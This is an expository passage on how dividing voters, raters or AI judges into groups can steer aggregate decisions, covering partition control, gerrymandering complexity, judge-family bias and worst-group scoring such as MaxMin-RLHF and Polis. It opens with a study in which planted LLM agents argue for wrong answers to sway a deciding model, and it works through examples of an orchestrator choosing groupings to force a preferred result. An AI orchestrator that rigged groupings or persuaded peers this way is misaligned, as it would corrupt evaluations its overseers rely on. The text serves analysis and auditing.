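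A branch lead that is a language model may not follow the majority either. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, had one model read the answers and arguments of five others before making a final decision. They instructed some of the five to argue for a particular wrong answer. Most of the deciding models withstood one or two such opponents, but their accuracy collapsed with three. Even a single opponent did more damage when its argument was longer. If one persuasive agent could decide its branch's answer, two in different branches could decide the verdict of all nine.

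Ko and colleagues also found that on several tasks, opponents from the Qwen family misled a Qwen model more than opponents based on GPT-4o did. How persuasive an agent is may therefore depend partly on which lead it reports to.

### Grouping judges by family

Model families also matter in evaluation because judges may favour answers from their own family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Judges Matters*, using four families of openly available models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 prompts, one judge from each family compared the answers from every pair of families in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgments.

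A strong family may get high support from its own judge simply because its answers are good. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared the support each family's answers received from its own judge with the support they received from the other three judges. Every family received more support from its own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

They then changed the panel and compared the results with those of the balanced four-judge panel. When one judge shared a family with one of the two candidates, 18.5 percent of the pairwise outcomes changed. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2 and 13.4 percent of outcomes. With Qwen as the only judge, 22.1 percent changed. With Gemma as the only judge, 58.3 percent changed, although much of that figure is due to Gemma's tendency to choose whichever answer came first. These experiments do not measure the effect of grouping,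 because they changed which judges were on the panel instead of sorting a fixed set of judges into different groups.

One possible remedy is to give each family one branch, so that a company's models can determine only one verdict, however many it enters. The calculation with three near-copies supports this when members of a family nearly always vote alike and different families err independently, conditions that real families meet only loosely.

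In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was about 0.44 between judges from the same company and 0.39 between judges from different companies. The three most similar pairs were all from different companies: Claude and Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude, and Mistral and DeepSeek. Keeping only the best judge from each company lowered the effective number of votes from 2.18 to 1.93. Having seven judges instead of nine explains part of the drop, since seven judges with the original average correlation would give 2.09. The rest came from the best judges' tendency to fail on the same hard items.

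Other studies find a larger family effect. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 models that answer questions about images and found average correlations of 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 349 models, sharing a developer and sharing an architecture were each associated with a rate about seven percentage points higher. More accurate models also shared more errors, regardless of developer. After adjusting for the models' ability and the task, Li and Hai could not distinguish the family effect from zero.

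*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies. Giving each company its own branch would therefore leave much of the overlap in place.

#### What counts as a family

Grouping by family also requires someone to define a family, and the definition can decide the result. Suppose Kohli's nine judges compare two answers. Claude, Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek prefer A, while GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Qwen and two Llama models prefer B. The votes are invented, but the second definition below uses the similarities that Kohli measured, by joining the judges in the three most similar pairs:

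| Definition of a family | Branches won by A | Branches won by B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same company | Anthropic, Google, Mistral, DeepSeek | OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba | A, 4–3 |
| Most similar errors | Claude with Gemini and GPT-4o; Mistral with DeepSeek | GPT-4o mini, Qwen, each Llama model | B, 4–2 |
| No families, nine votes | | | B, 5–4 |

Grouping by company helps A because B's supporters include two pairs of models from the same company, and each pair counts once. Grouping by similar errors merges four of A's potential branches into two. Either definition would sound reasonable to someone who had not seen the votes.

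There are many other ways to group models. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) uses models' internal weights to distinguish models built on the same pretrained base, models in the same series, and models of independent origin. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) looks for false answers that models share. It finds signs of shared training between models and their publicly known descendants, including those produced by distillation (training one model on another's outputs). If one company distils a model from another company's, the new model could reasonably be grouped with either company's models.

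Defining families by behaviour avoids disputes about ancestry, but it still requires choices, such as how many clusters to use. *Hidden Clones* grouped its 17 models by their errors alone. The clusters only partly matched the known families, and the match improved as the number of clusters rose from nine to twelve, because some families contain distinct sub-families.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives three ways to find five judges that are likely to err together. The first uses only the judges' votes and the order of the answers, and picks the judges that most strongly favour the first or second position. The second uses a small set of items with known answers and picks the judges that most often accept wrong ones. The third uses the same kind of set and picks the judges with the largest difference between positions. The three methods may pick different judges, and a number other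 than five could be chosen.

If a designer fixes the definition before the judges vote, nobody can pick it to suit those votes. But a designer who knows how the judges usually vote could still choose a definition that favours one side.

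## Groups that nominate candidates for a final vote

In the classical 1992 model of control by partition, the chooser splits the voters into two groups, each group elects a nominee from the full list of options, and all the voters then choose between the nominees. Hemaspaandra and colleagues describe the groups as subcommittees of one committee.

An AI system could work the same way. Suppose fourteen agents must choose one of three candidate answers. An orchestrator divides them into two subcommittees of seven, each subcommittee nominates one answer, and all fourteen agents then vote on the nominees. The orchestrator can influence which answers reach the final vote by how it divides the agents.

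The final vote protects an option that more than half of all voters put first, whereas a majority of group majorities can defeat an option with nearly three quarters of the votes. If each voter votes for one option, an option with more than half of all votes also has more than half in at least one group, no matter how many groups there are or how the chooser divides the voters. It therefore reaches the final and wins. So the chooser can't overturn a clear result between only two options. With three or more, the leading option may have less than half the votes, and the chooser can try to keep it out of the final.

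Much depends on how a group's vote handles a tie for first place. Under the ties-eliminate rule, the group nominates nobody. Under ties-promote, all the tied options advance. The chooser's goal also matters. Constructive control means making a particular option the sole winner, while destructive control means preventing that, so it succeeds even if the vote ends in a tie or produces no winner.

### Keeping the front-runner out of the final

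Erdélyi and colleagues give an example that fits the fourteen agents. Five vote for answer p, six for b and three for c, and the orchestrator wants p to win:

| | Votes for p | Votes for b | Votes for c | Nominee under ties-eliminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 | p |
| Group 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | None, because b and c tie |
| All 14 agents | 5 | 6 | 3 | |

Since p is the only nominee, it wins unopposed, even though b leads the pooled vote. If c's supporters all prefer b to p, nine of the fourteen agents would choose b over p.

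Under ties-promote, the same groups would send all three answers to the final, and b would win with six votes. The orchestrator could still make p win by using groups of different sizes. If one group has p's five supporters and four of b's, and the other has c's three supporters and b's other two, the nominees are p and c. Then p wins if at least three of b's supporters prefer it to c. This does not work with two groups of seven, so in this example ties-promote and equal groups together protect b from elimination before the final.

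Erdélyi and colleagues use the example to show that the obvious plan of keeping all five p supporters together can fail when the groups must be equal in size. Their group of seven then has room for only two other agents, so at least four of b's supporters end up in the other group, where c has at most three. That makes b a nominee, and b beats p in the final if c's supporters prefer b to p. Moving one p supporter to the second group makes room for a third b supporter in the first, which leaves b and c tied in the second.

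There are 1,716 ways to split fourteen agents into two groups of seven. If c's supporters prefer b to p, 100 of these splits make p the winner under ties-eliminate. A random split would therefore make p win about 6 percent of the time, and an orchestrator that knew the votes could find such a split after trying about 17 random ones on average.

Under ties-eliminate, even the least popular option can win. Suppose 100 voters give 49 votes to X, 30 to Y and 21 to Z. The chooser puts all of Y's supporters in one group with 30 of X's, so X and Y tie and neither advances. The other group has X's remaining 19 supporters and all 21 of Z's, so Z becomes the only nominee and wins.

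Steering does not always require a tie. In approval voting, each voter approves as many options as they like, and the option with the most approvals wins. In an example from Hemaspaandra and colleagues, seven voters give X five approvals and Y and Z four each:

| | Ballots | X | Y | Z | Nominee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Two approve X and Y, one approves only Y | 2 | 3 | 0 | Y |
| Group 2 | Three approve X and Z, one approves Y and Z | 3 | 1 | 4 | Z |
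| All 7 voters | | 5 | 4 | 4 | |

X never reaches the final, although five of the seven voters approve of it. This example comes from a correction that Hemaspaandra and colleagues published in March 2026. Their original algorithm for stopping an option under approval voting with ties-promote would have wrongly reported that nobody could stop X. They fixed the algorithm, and their conclusion that the problem is easy still stands.

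Condorcet voting elects an option only if it beats every other option head to head, so a group can fail to nominate anyone even without a tie for first place. In another of their examples, with seven voters, X beats both Y and Z four to three. The chooser puts two voters who disagree about X and Y in one group, so that group has no winner. In the other group, Z beats both rivals three to two, and it wins the final unopposed.

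### How hard it is to find a partition

Small examples like these can be solved by hand, but researchers in computational social choice study how the work grows with the number of voters and options. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. A problem is NP-complete if proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time and a polynomial-time algorithm for solving it would yield one for every other problem whose solutions can be checked that fast. Nobody has found such an algorithm for any NP-complete problem.

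Hemaspaandra and colleagues completed the set of results below for two groups and a final vote. Under plurality, each voter votes for one option.

| Voting rule | Making an option win | Stopping an option |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, ties-eliminate | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Plurality, ties-promote | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Approval, either tie rule | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
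| Condorcet | NP-complete | Polynomial time |

For the polynomial entries that they proved, their algorithms also produce a partition that works whenever one exists.

#### Why plurality with ties-eliminate is easy

Under ties-eliminate, each group nominates at most one option, which leaves few ways for p to win. It has to be the sole nominee of one group. If it also wins the other group, or ties for first place there, then it already leads the pooled vote. If p does not lead, the chooser therefore has only two plans to consider. Write *s*(p) for the number of votes that p has among all voters:

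- **A weak opponent.** A rival d wins the other group, and p beats d in the final. The chooser puts all of p's supporters in the first group and all of d's in the second. Every other option has to stay at least one vote behind p in the first group and one behind d in the second, so it can have at most *s*(p) + *s*(d) − 2 votes in total.
- **A tie between rivals.** Two rivals tie in the other group, which then nominates nobody. If d is the less popular of the two, this works when no rival of p has more than *s*(p) + *s*(d) − 1 votes.

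In the 5–6–3 example, b has six votes. The first plan, with c as the opponent, allows b up to six votes, and the second allows up to seven, so both plans work if the groups can be of any size and p beats c head to head.

With ten options, p has nine possible opponents under the first plan and 36 possible pairs of rivals under the second. Once the chooser has the vote totals and head-to-head results, 45 tests are enough, regardless of the number of voters.

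Under ties-promote, any set of options may advance from a group. Ten options form 1,023 possible sets of nominees, and fifty form more than 10^15. Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved that letting any set advance makes the problem NP-complete.

#### Why stopping an option is often easier

To keep a front-runner out of the final, the chooser needs only two rivals, one to match or beat it in each group. For approval and Condorcet voting, the algorithms test whether each pair of rivals can do this. Making a particular option win is harder because it must hold off all its rivals at once.

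Under plurality with ties-eliminate, a chooser can always stop a front-runner that has no more votes than its two closest rivals combined, as when X has 49 votes and Y and Z together have 51. With only three options, this covers every front-runner with half the votes or fewer.

Two standard types of control can have different definitions but be the same problem, meaning that the chooser succeeds in exactly the same elections under both. Earlier researchers had found seven pairs that coincide in this way under every voting rule. Chavrimootoo and colleagues proved that a constructive type never coincides with a destructive one, whatever the voting rule. A proof that one goal is hard to achieve therefore doesn't by itself show that the other is hard.

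#### Approximate solutions do not help

Many NP-complete problems have fast algorithms that find nearly optimal solutions, which may be good enough in practice. In *Approximating Electoral Control Problems*, Bui, Chavrimootoo and colleagues (2025) asked whether a chooser could benefit from such algorithms, and found that one could when adding voters to an approval election. Finding the smallest set of extra voters that makes an option win is NP-complete, but a fast algorithm can find a set that is at most a logarithmic factor larger than the smallest.

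Partition control, by contrast, does not become easier when approximate solutions are allowed. Even if a researcher rates partitions, for instance by how equal the groups are, and accepts one with a less than ideal rating, that partition must still make the chosen option win, so finding it solves the original problem. Bui and colleagues conclude that no polynomial-time approximation exists for any NP-complete type of partition control unless polynomial-time algorithms exist for all NP-complete problems. The same holds when votes have different weights.

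### Equal groups, more groups and voters who stay together

The classical model places no limit on group sizes. Erdélyi and colleagues point out that it would let a chooser divide a state of 100 million people into one district of three voters and another with everyone else. They studied three more realistic versions.

When the two groups must be equal in size, or differ by one if the number of voters is odd, plurality with ties-eliminate remains solvable in polynomial time. The algorithm tries every possible number of supporters of p in the first group, then moves other voters across until the sizes match. The NP-complete entries in the table remain NP-complete. An equal-size rule can also make the calculation easier, as Erdélyi and colleagues showed with a voting system built for the purpose. Equal groups may reduce the number of results a chooser can obtain, as in the 5–6–3 example under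 ties-promote, but for these three voting rules they do not turn an easy calculation into an NP-complete one.

The second version has a fixed number of groups, such as three study sections that each pass a best choice to a dean. For plurality with ties-eliminate, the problem can be solved in polynomial time for any fixed number of groups. The method in the proof tries every combination of the groups' possible winners, or pairs of tied leaders, and their winning scores. With three options and 100 voters, each group has up to 600 possibilities, so there are up to 216 million combinations for three groups and about 6 × 10^27 for ten. The method counts as polynomial because the number of groups is fixed in advance, but nobody could run it in this form for ten groups.

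In the third version, certain voters must stay together, such as people who live at the same address. The problem then becomes NP-complete for plurality with ties-eliminate. The easy algorithm relies on putting an exact number of each option's supporters in a group, and blocks of voters with mixed opinions make this impossible. An AI pipeline might have a similar rule that keeps all the annotators from one contractor, or all the models from one company, in the same group. Such a rule gives little protection if there are few blocks, because 20 blocks can form two groups in only about half a million ways.

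### Districts without a final vote

Elections by political district usually have no final vote by the whole electorate. The option that wins the most districts wins overall, as in a majority of group majorities, though there may be more than two options. Many researchers also require each district to be connected, so that the chooser can't combine voters from opposite ends of a state. Dey (2020), in *Gerrymandering*, notes that this requirement may be unnecessary for elections within an organisation or on an online platform. It may also be unnecessary for most groupings of raters or models.

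Dey's chooser starts with existing districts and can move voters between them up to a limit. If some moves count more toward the limit than others, deciding whether the chooser can succeed within it is NP-complete, even with two options and districts that need not be connected. If every move counts the same, the problem is still NP-complete in general, but it can be solved in polynomial time when the number of districts, the number of options or the limit is fixed.

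The smallest number of moves that changes the winner also measures how robust a grouping is. In the nine-vote example, the swap that turns the 3, 1, 0 split into 2, 2, 0 counts as two moves, and a single move can produce at most a tie. A designer could calculate this number for a panel and be cautious about results that depend on one or two placements.

Some restrictions on the groups leave the problem hard. *Gerrymandering on graphs* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2021) shows that it is NP-complete even when the voters stand in a line and every district is an unbroken stretch of that line. A pipeline that cuts a time-ordered stream of ratings into consecutive batches has this structure. But the proof relies on an unlimited number of options, and for any fixed number a polynomial-time algorithm exists. The paper also gives an algorithm whose running time grows like 2.619^*k* for *k* districts,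 multiplied by a polynomial in the numbers of voters and options. For ten batches, 2.619^*k* is only about 15,000.

Gupta and colleagues cite a proof that the problem is NP-complete when voters have different weights, even with just two options, two districts and freedom to group voters regardless of geography. The result could apply to a panel that gives more reliable judges more weight, but the difficulty depends on very large or finely graded weights. If 100 judges have whole-number weights from 1 to 10, no option can have a total above 1,000, and a program can quickly list every total that a group could reach.

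A neutral-looking rule for assigning voters does not remove the chooser's influence either. Eiben, Fomin and colleagues (2020), in *Manipulating Districts to Win Elections*, studied elections in which everyone votes at the nearest ballot box and the chooser decides where the boxes go. In the corresponding AI design, the chooser would select several reference profiles, and each rater would be assigned to the most similar one. The problem is NP-complete even with two options, but Eiben and colleagues note that trying every set of locations is feasible when there are few districts. For example, three boxes and 20 possible locations give only 1,140 sets.

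Even if the groups are fixed in advance, someone could still steer the result by choosing which candidates go to which group. *The Cost of Failure* (Chavrimootoo and Jeansonne, 2026) considers a party that can't redraw the districts but can decide where each of its candidates runs, and wants all of them to win. In an AI pipeline, this would mean keeping the panels fixed and choosing which candidate answers each panel sees.

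### Whether hardness protects an AI pipeline

Many AI panels are small enough that whoever chooses the groups can try every possible grouping. Nine voters can form three groups of three in 280 ways, and twelve voters can form three groups of four in 5,775 ways. In the model with two groups and a final vote, 20 voters can split in about half a million ways. An ordinary computer can check all of these, whatever the voting rule or tie-breaking method.

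The number of partitions grows quickly, reaching about 6.5 × 10^85 for 100 voters in ten groups of ten. But most of these only swap supporters of the same option between groups, which doesn't change the result. When there are two options and the winner is the one with a majority in most groups, someone choosing the groups to make A win only has to check that A has at least 36 supporters, enough for six in each of six groups.

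The same shortcut works with a few more options. In the example with 49, 30 and 21 votes, the result of the group stage depends only on how many of each option's supporters go into the first group. There are 50 × 31 × 22 = 34,100 cases, including those in which one group is empty, and a program can check them all as easily under ties-promote as under ties-eliminate. With 100 voters and three options, approval and Condorcet voting require checking at most about 30 million cases, because only six kinds of ballot affect the result. The NP-complete entries in the table therefore offer no real protection to a panel that chooses among three labels, as Kohli's nine judges did.

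Hardness matters more when there are many options. If 100 agents spread their votes evenly over 50 candidate answers, the chooser has about 7 × 10^23 cases to consider under plurality. A system in which many agents choose among many drafts or research ideas could involve similar numbers of cases, especially if it uses ties-promote or keeps certain agents together.

Even then, NP-completeness concerns the worst case. No known algorithm is fast on every possible set of votes, but the votes in a particular pipeline may be easy to exploit. Erdélyi and colleagues acknowledge that heuristics, which are fast methods without a guarantee of success, often do well on NP-hard election problems. They add that, unless a widely held conjecture is false, every such method must fail on a number of inputs that grows very quickly with input size. A heuristic could still succeed in most cases, and a chooser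 who wants to influence many decisions does not need to succeed every time.

Someone who forms the groups before anyone votes must also predict the votes, which may be a bigger obstacle than calculating which grouping to use.

An auditor who sees the votes afterwards can use the same methods to find out how much the grouping mattered. For the twelve annotators in the study by Yang and colleagues, trying every grouping on all 200 prompts would take 1,155,000 checks. The auditor could then report the share of groupings that would have changed each prompt's label.

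## Group averages, worst-off groups and agreement across groups

Some designers group raters on purpose, by age, education, nationality or opinion, so that a large group cannot outweigh a small one. Each group gets a rate, such as the share of its members who approve of an answer, and a second rule averages the rates, takes the lowest or multiplies them. Because the grouping is meant to protect small groups, the pooled result has a weaker claim to be the fair one than in the earlier examples, but someone still has to choose the groups.

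### The weight of one rater

Suppose a designer averages the means of *m* groups. A rater in a group of *n* people determines 1/*n* of that group's mean, which in turn makes up 1/*m* of the result. The rater's weight is therefore

1/(*mn*).

If all the groups are the same size, *mn* is the total number of raters, so every rater has the same weight and the result equals the pooled mean no matter who is in which group.

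When groups differ in size, the average of their means depends on who is in which group. Suppose 40 of 100 raters approve of an answer, and whoever sets the groups puts 20 of the approvers in one group and everyone else in another. The group means are 100 percent and 25 percent, which average to 62.5 percent, so an answer that most raters rejected appears to have majority approval. This happens because each rater in the small group counts four times as much as each rater in the large one.

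For two groups, the average of the group means differs from the pooled mean by

(½ − *w*)(*a*₁ − *a*₂),

where *w* is the first group's share of the raters and *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the two approval rates. In the example this is 0.3 × 0.75, or 22.5 percentage points. The grouping has no effect if the groups are equally large or if they approve at the same rate. A minimum group size limits the chooser, but only when it is close to half of all the raters:

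| Smallest group allowed | Lowest possible result | Highest possible result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.2% | 69.7% |
| 10 | 22.2% | 66.7% |
| 20 | 25.0% | 62.5% |
| 40 | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 40.0% | 40.0% |

The number of groups also affects the result. If the chooser divides the 80 raters into four groups of 20, each with five approvers, the result falls back to 40 percent, because the unanimous group now makes up one fifth of the average instead of half. Designers make similar decisions whenever they choose demographic categories, such as whether to treat people from a whole continent as one group or several.

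Real panels can be very uneven. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, use a dataset called DICES-350, in which 123 people rated the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. They list the raters by gender, age, race and education. Applying the formula to their numbers gives these weights:

| Groups | Smallest group | Weight of each member | Largest group | Weight of each member |
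|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (2) | 61 men | 0.82% | 62 women | 0.81% |
| Age (3) | 31 from Generation X or older | 1.08% | 56 from Generation Z | 0.60% |
| Race (5) | 16 multiracial | 1.25% | 30 white | 0.67% |
| Education (3) | 7 "other" | 4.76% | 75 with a college degree | 0.44% |

Without groups, each rater would carry 0.81 percent of the weight. Averaging by education would give each of the seven people in the "other" category almost 11 times the weight of a college graduate, although nobody would design a panel to protect that category.

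### Reasons to give groups equal weight

Weighting groups equally can correct for a panel that does not match the people it is meant to represent. Suppose the group of 20 in the first example speaks one language and the group of 80 another, but the product's users are split evenly between the two. If the raters are typical of their language groups, 62.5 percent of users would approve, and the pooled figure of 40 percent is misleading.

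If only a tenth of the users speak the first language, however, the right figure is 32.5 percent. The average of the group means is 30 points too high, and the pooled mean is 7.5 points too high. A designer who knows that a group makes up a share *P* of the users can weight each of the group's *n* raters by *P*/*n*, which gives the right figure in either case. The designer must still decide which characteristics to correct for.

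Pooling does not avoid such decisions. A reward model learns to predict the answers people prefer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that when a reward model is trained on the pooled labels of an unrepresentative set of contractors, an AI model trained with it follows an implicit aggregation rule and not society's preferences.

Extra weight may also be justified when the panel matches the population perfectly. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied a proposal for deciding whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The proposal represents each person's preferences as a vector, a list of numbers for how much each feature of an outcome matters to them, and averages the vectors of the whole population. The researchers modelled a majority and a minority, with the same preferences within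 each group, and counted how often the minority got its way when the two groups disagreed.

The minority wins a smaller share of disputes than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows as the two groups' preferences diverge. In the two-dimensional version of the model, a 20 percent minority wins 15.6 percent of disputes if the groups' preference vectors are at right angles, but only 6.0 percent if they are 150 degrees apart. Averaging one vector per group would give each side half of the disputes, far more than the minority's 20 percent share of the population. To win exactly 20 percent, the minority would need a weight of about 25 percent at right angles and 37 percent at 150 degrees.

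These figures assume that each group answers honestly. Feffer and colleagues show that if groups can misstate their preferences to pull the average their way, the model sometimes has no stable outcome in which each group settles on one answer. Whenever such an outcome exists, the majority wins every dispute.

Giving some raters extra weight also makes the result less precise, because it then depends heavily on a few people. If opinions vary equally within every group, averaging the 123 raters of DICES-350 by education gives about the same precision as 50 equally weighted raters. Averaging them by race reduces precision much less, to that of about 117 equally weighted raters.

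How much these choices change a result depends on how much the groups disagree. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined a dataset in which crowdworkers and screened experts compared the same pairs of answers from six AI models. On the 2,885 pairs where each pool was unanimous, the pools picked opposite winners 9.2 percent of the time. They still ranked the six models in the same order because many of the differences cancelled out.

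Using the crowd's labels instead of the experts' changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. If a designer averaged the two pools' win rates and raised the crowd's weight from 50 to 80 percent, no win rate would change by more than 0.84 points. That could still reverse the order of two close models, and the two closest were 0.8 points apart. Jha estimates that if ten models were spread over the same range of win rates, switching pools would change the ranking 86 percent of the time. Reward models learn from individual comparisons, so Jha suspects that they benefit less from the cancellation.

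### Following the worst-off group

A stronger way to protect small groups is to score each option by its lowest approval rate in any group. The online deliberation platform Remesh scores comments this way (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026, *The Structure of Bridging*). The United Nations has used Remesh for peacebuilding in Libya. Remesh's users typically specify the groups, such as Israelis and Palestinians, in advance.

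Suppose 90 of 100 raters approve of an option. If the ten who object form their own group, the option's lowest approval rate in any group is zero, so they have a veto. If the chooser instead spreads them evenly over ten groups of ten, the lowest rate is 90 percent and they no longer have a veto.

The lowest group rate cannot exceed the pooled rate, because the pooled rate is a weighted average of the group rates. The chooser therefore cannot raise a favourite's score above its overall support, but can lower its rivals' scores. Suppose a second option has 60 approvals, six of them from the ten people who object to the first. With those ten in their own group, the second option has 60 percent support in both groups and beats the first, which has 90 percent support overall.

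Small groups can also lower the score by chance. If the ten groups of ten are random, at least three of the ten objectors land in the same group about 53 percent of the time, and the option's score is then 70 percent or less. So two equally popular options could get quite different scores even if group membership had nothing to do with opinion.

#### Training a model for the worst-off group

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which normally fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) describes an alternative by Chakraborty and colleagues called MaxMin-RLHF, which fits a separate reward model to each group. It then trains the language model π to make

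min over groups *g* of *F*_*g*(π)

as large as possible. Here *F*_*g*(π) is the average reward that group *g*'s reward model assigns to π's answers, minus a penalty if π drifts too far from the original model. An improvement for a group that is already better off does not raise this objective.

Very small groups may not get the protection that the formula is meant to provide. *SharedRep-RLHF* reports that as the minority's share of the data shrinks, MaxMin-RLHF produces answers that score worse with the minority. A likely reason is that its reward model has too few examples to learn from. The paper proposes learning the values that groups share from everyone's data, and only the differences from each group's own. With MaxMin-RLHF, isolating a tiny group may give it a formal veto while training the language model on a poor estimate of what that group wants.

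It can also be unclear which group is worst off. A reward model that learns from comparisons learns only the differences between answers, so adding a constant to all of one group's rewards leaves its predicted preferences unchanged. Suppose these are the rewards for two answers:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Group 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Lowest reward | 0.5 | 1 |
| Group 2 after adding 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
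| New lowest reward | 2 | 1 |

The rule selects B before the change and A after it, even though group 2 still prefers B by the same margin. Whoever decides how to put the groups' rewards on a common scale can therefore influence the result without moving any raters between groups.

Research on such methods continued in 2026, though they were not yet standard practice. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that training on averaged preferences systematically under-serves minorities. Its experiments use controlled data and fixed assumptions about the groups, and it leaves adaptive grouping and deployed systems to later work. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* credits MaxMin-RLHF and several other methods with making the aggregation rule more explicit, but notes that some links to social choice are "preprint-level rather than settled practice".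 In October 2026, *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* examined what training on preferences can guarantee to each group.

### A judge model that must pass in every group

Worst-group rules can also decide which judge models a developer may use. Omar and colleagues designed a test of whether a judge model can replace a human annotator. The test draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and measures the change in agreement among the three labels. It repeats this on many random samples of the items. The model passes if the results show with 95 percent confidence that the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10 percent.

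Omar and colleagues tested 11 judge models on DICES-350, each with its best prompting method. Four passed when the human labels came from the whole pool: Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro and Gemma-3-12B, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra. The researchers then repeated the test within each of the 13 demographic groups, drawing all three human labels from the same group. Only Gemma-3-12B passed in all 13. The other three failed among the 22 Latinx raters, and GPT-5.6-Luna also failed in two other groups.

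These 13 groups are not one partition. Each rater belongs to four of them, one for each characteristic. A developer who tested only one characteristic would approve a different number of judges depending on which it was:

| Groups in which a judge must pass | Judges that pass |
|---|---|
| Whole pool | 4 |
| Both gender groups | 4 |
| All three education groups | 4 |
| All three age groups | 3 |
| All five racial groups | 1 |
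| All 13 groups | 1 |

Each additional group makes it harder for a judge to pass. A judge with a 95 percent chance of passing each of 13 independent tests has only a 51 percent chance of passing them all. The real tests overlap, so this figure does not apply to them exactly, but a developer looking for a reason to reject a judge could keep adding groups until the judge failed.

All the failures on DICES-350 were narrow. Three judges failed in the same group, which may reflect a real difference in how its members see safety. But all three were tested against the same 22 people's labels, so anything unusual about those people would have affected all three results. The test was also slightly stricter for the Latinx group, because its raters agreed with one another more than those in any other group did, and the permitted loss of agreement is smaller when the humans agree more.

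Some of the passes are also weak evidence. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Eight of the 13 groups were below 0.2.

Their simulations show why a developer might still want separate tests. The simulated annotators formed a larger and a smaller group, which disagreed about the correct label. A model that followed the larger group usually passed the pooled test. When the larger group dominated the pool, a model that followed the smaller group rarely passed, even if, by the smaller group's standard, it made fewer errors than the human annotators.

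### Multiplying agreement across groups

Polis is an online platform where people agree or disagree with short statements, or pass, and can submit statements of their own. It ranks the statements by a measure that rewards support from every group. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains how the measure works. For each group, the software adds 1 to the number of people who agree and 2 to the total number of votes, and divides the first number by the second. It then multiplies the results together:

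∏ (*A*_*g* + 1)/(*V*_*g* + 2),

where *A*_*g* is the number of agreements in group *g* and *V*_*g* the number of votes. The added numbers set a group's estimate to one half before anyone has voted, and they prevent division by zero.

This scoring is meant to counter the "tyranny of the majority". A statement with 70 to 80 percent support in every group should usually beat one that only the largest groups like. Even one small group can keep a statement from scoring well if all its members oppose it. If ten objectors among 100 people have their own group, the statement scores 1/12 × 91/92, or 0.08. If the ten are split evenly between two groups of 50, it scores (46/52)², or 0.78.

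Making the groups equal in size protects an average of group means, but not this product. Suppose 100 people vote on statements X and Y. Of these, 32 agree with both, 28 only with X, 24 only with Y and 16 with neither. X therefore has 60 agreements and Y has 56. Here are two ways to split the same people into groups of 50:

| | Both | X only | Y only | Neither | Total for X | Total for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
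| First split, group 1 | 28 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 28 |
| First split, group 2 | 4 | 6 | 24 | 16 | 10 | 28 |
| Second split, group 1 | 30 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 30 | 50 |
| Second split, group 2 | 2 | 28 | 4 | 16 | 30 | 6 |

These are the resulting scores:

| | X | Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| First split | 51/52 × 11/52 = 0.21 | 29/52 × 29/52 = 0.31 | Y |
| Second split | 31/52 × 31/52 = 0.36 | 51/52 × 7/52 = 0.13 | X |

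Whoever chooses the groups can make either statement win by spreading its supporters evenly across the groups and concentrating the other statement's supporters in one group. Scoring each statement by its lowest approval rate in any group would produce the same two winners. Averaging the group means would instead make X win under both splits, with 60 percent to Y's 56 percent.

Y would win in fewer than one in 10,000 random splits into equal groups. The result can change only if the groups are closely related to opinions about the statements. Polis's groups are likely to be, because the software forms them from the votes.

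When two groups differ in size, the product of their support rates favours equal numbers of supporters from each group, whereas the lowest rate favours equal percentages. Blair and colleagues consider 60 supporters in a population with groups of 70 and 30. If both groups support a statement at a rate of 60 percent, the product, leaving out the added 1 and 2, is 0.36. If 30 supporters come from each group, the rates are 43 and 100 percent and the product rises to 0.43.

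### How Polis forms its groups

The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* describes them as sets of participants who tend to agree with one another. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, and Blair and colleagues describe how the software finds them:

1. It arranges the votes in a table with one row per participant and one column per statement, and fills each gap with the average vote on that statement.
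2. It reduces each row to a point on a plane, using principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which the votes vary most.
3. It gathers nearby points into clusters with an algorithm called *k*-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of *k* centres and adjusts the centres.
4. It tries different numbers of groups, from two up to five, and selects one.

The software repeats these steps as votes come in. Each round starts from the previous round's result, so the final groups depend on the history of the conversation as well as the final votes.

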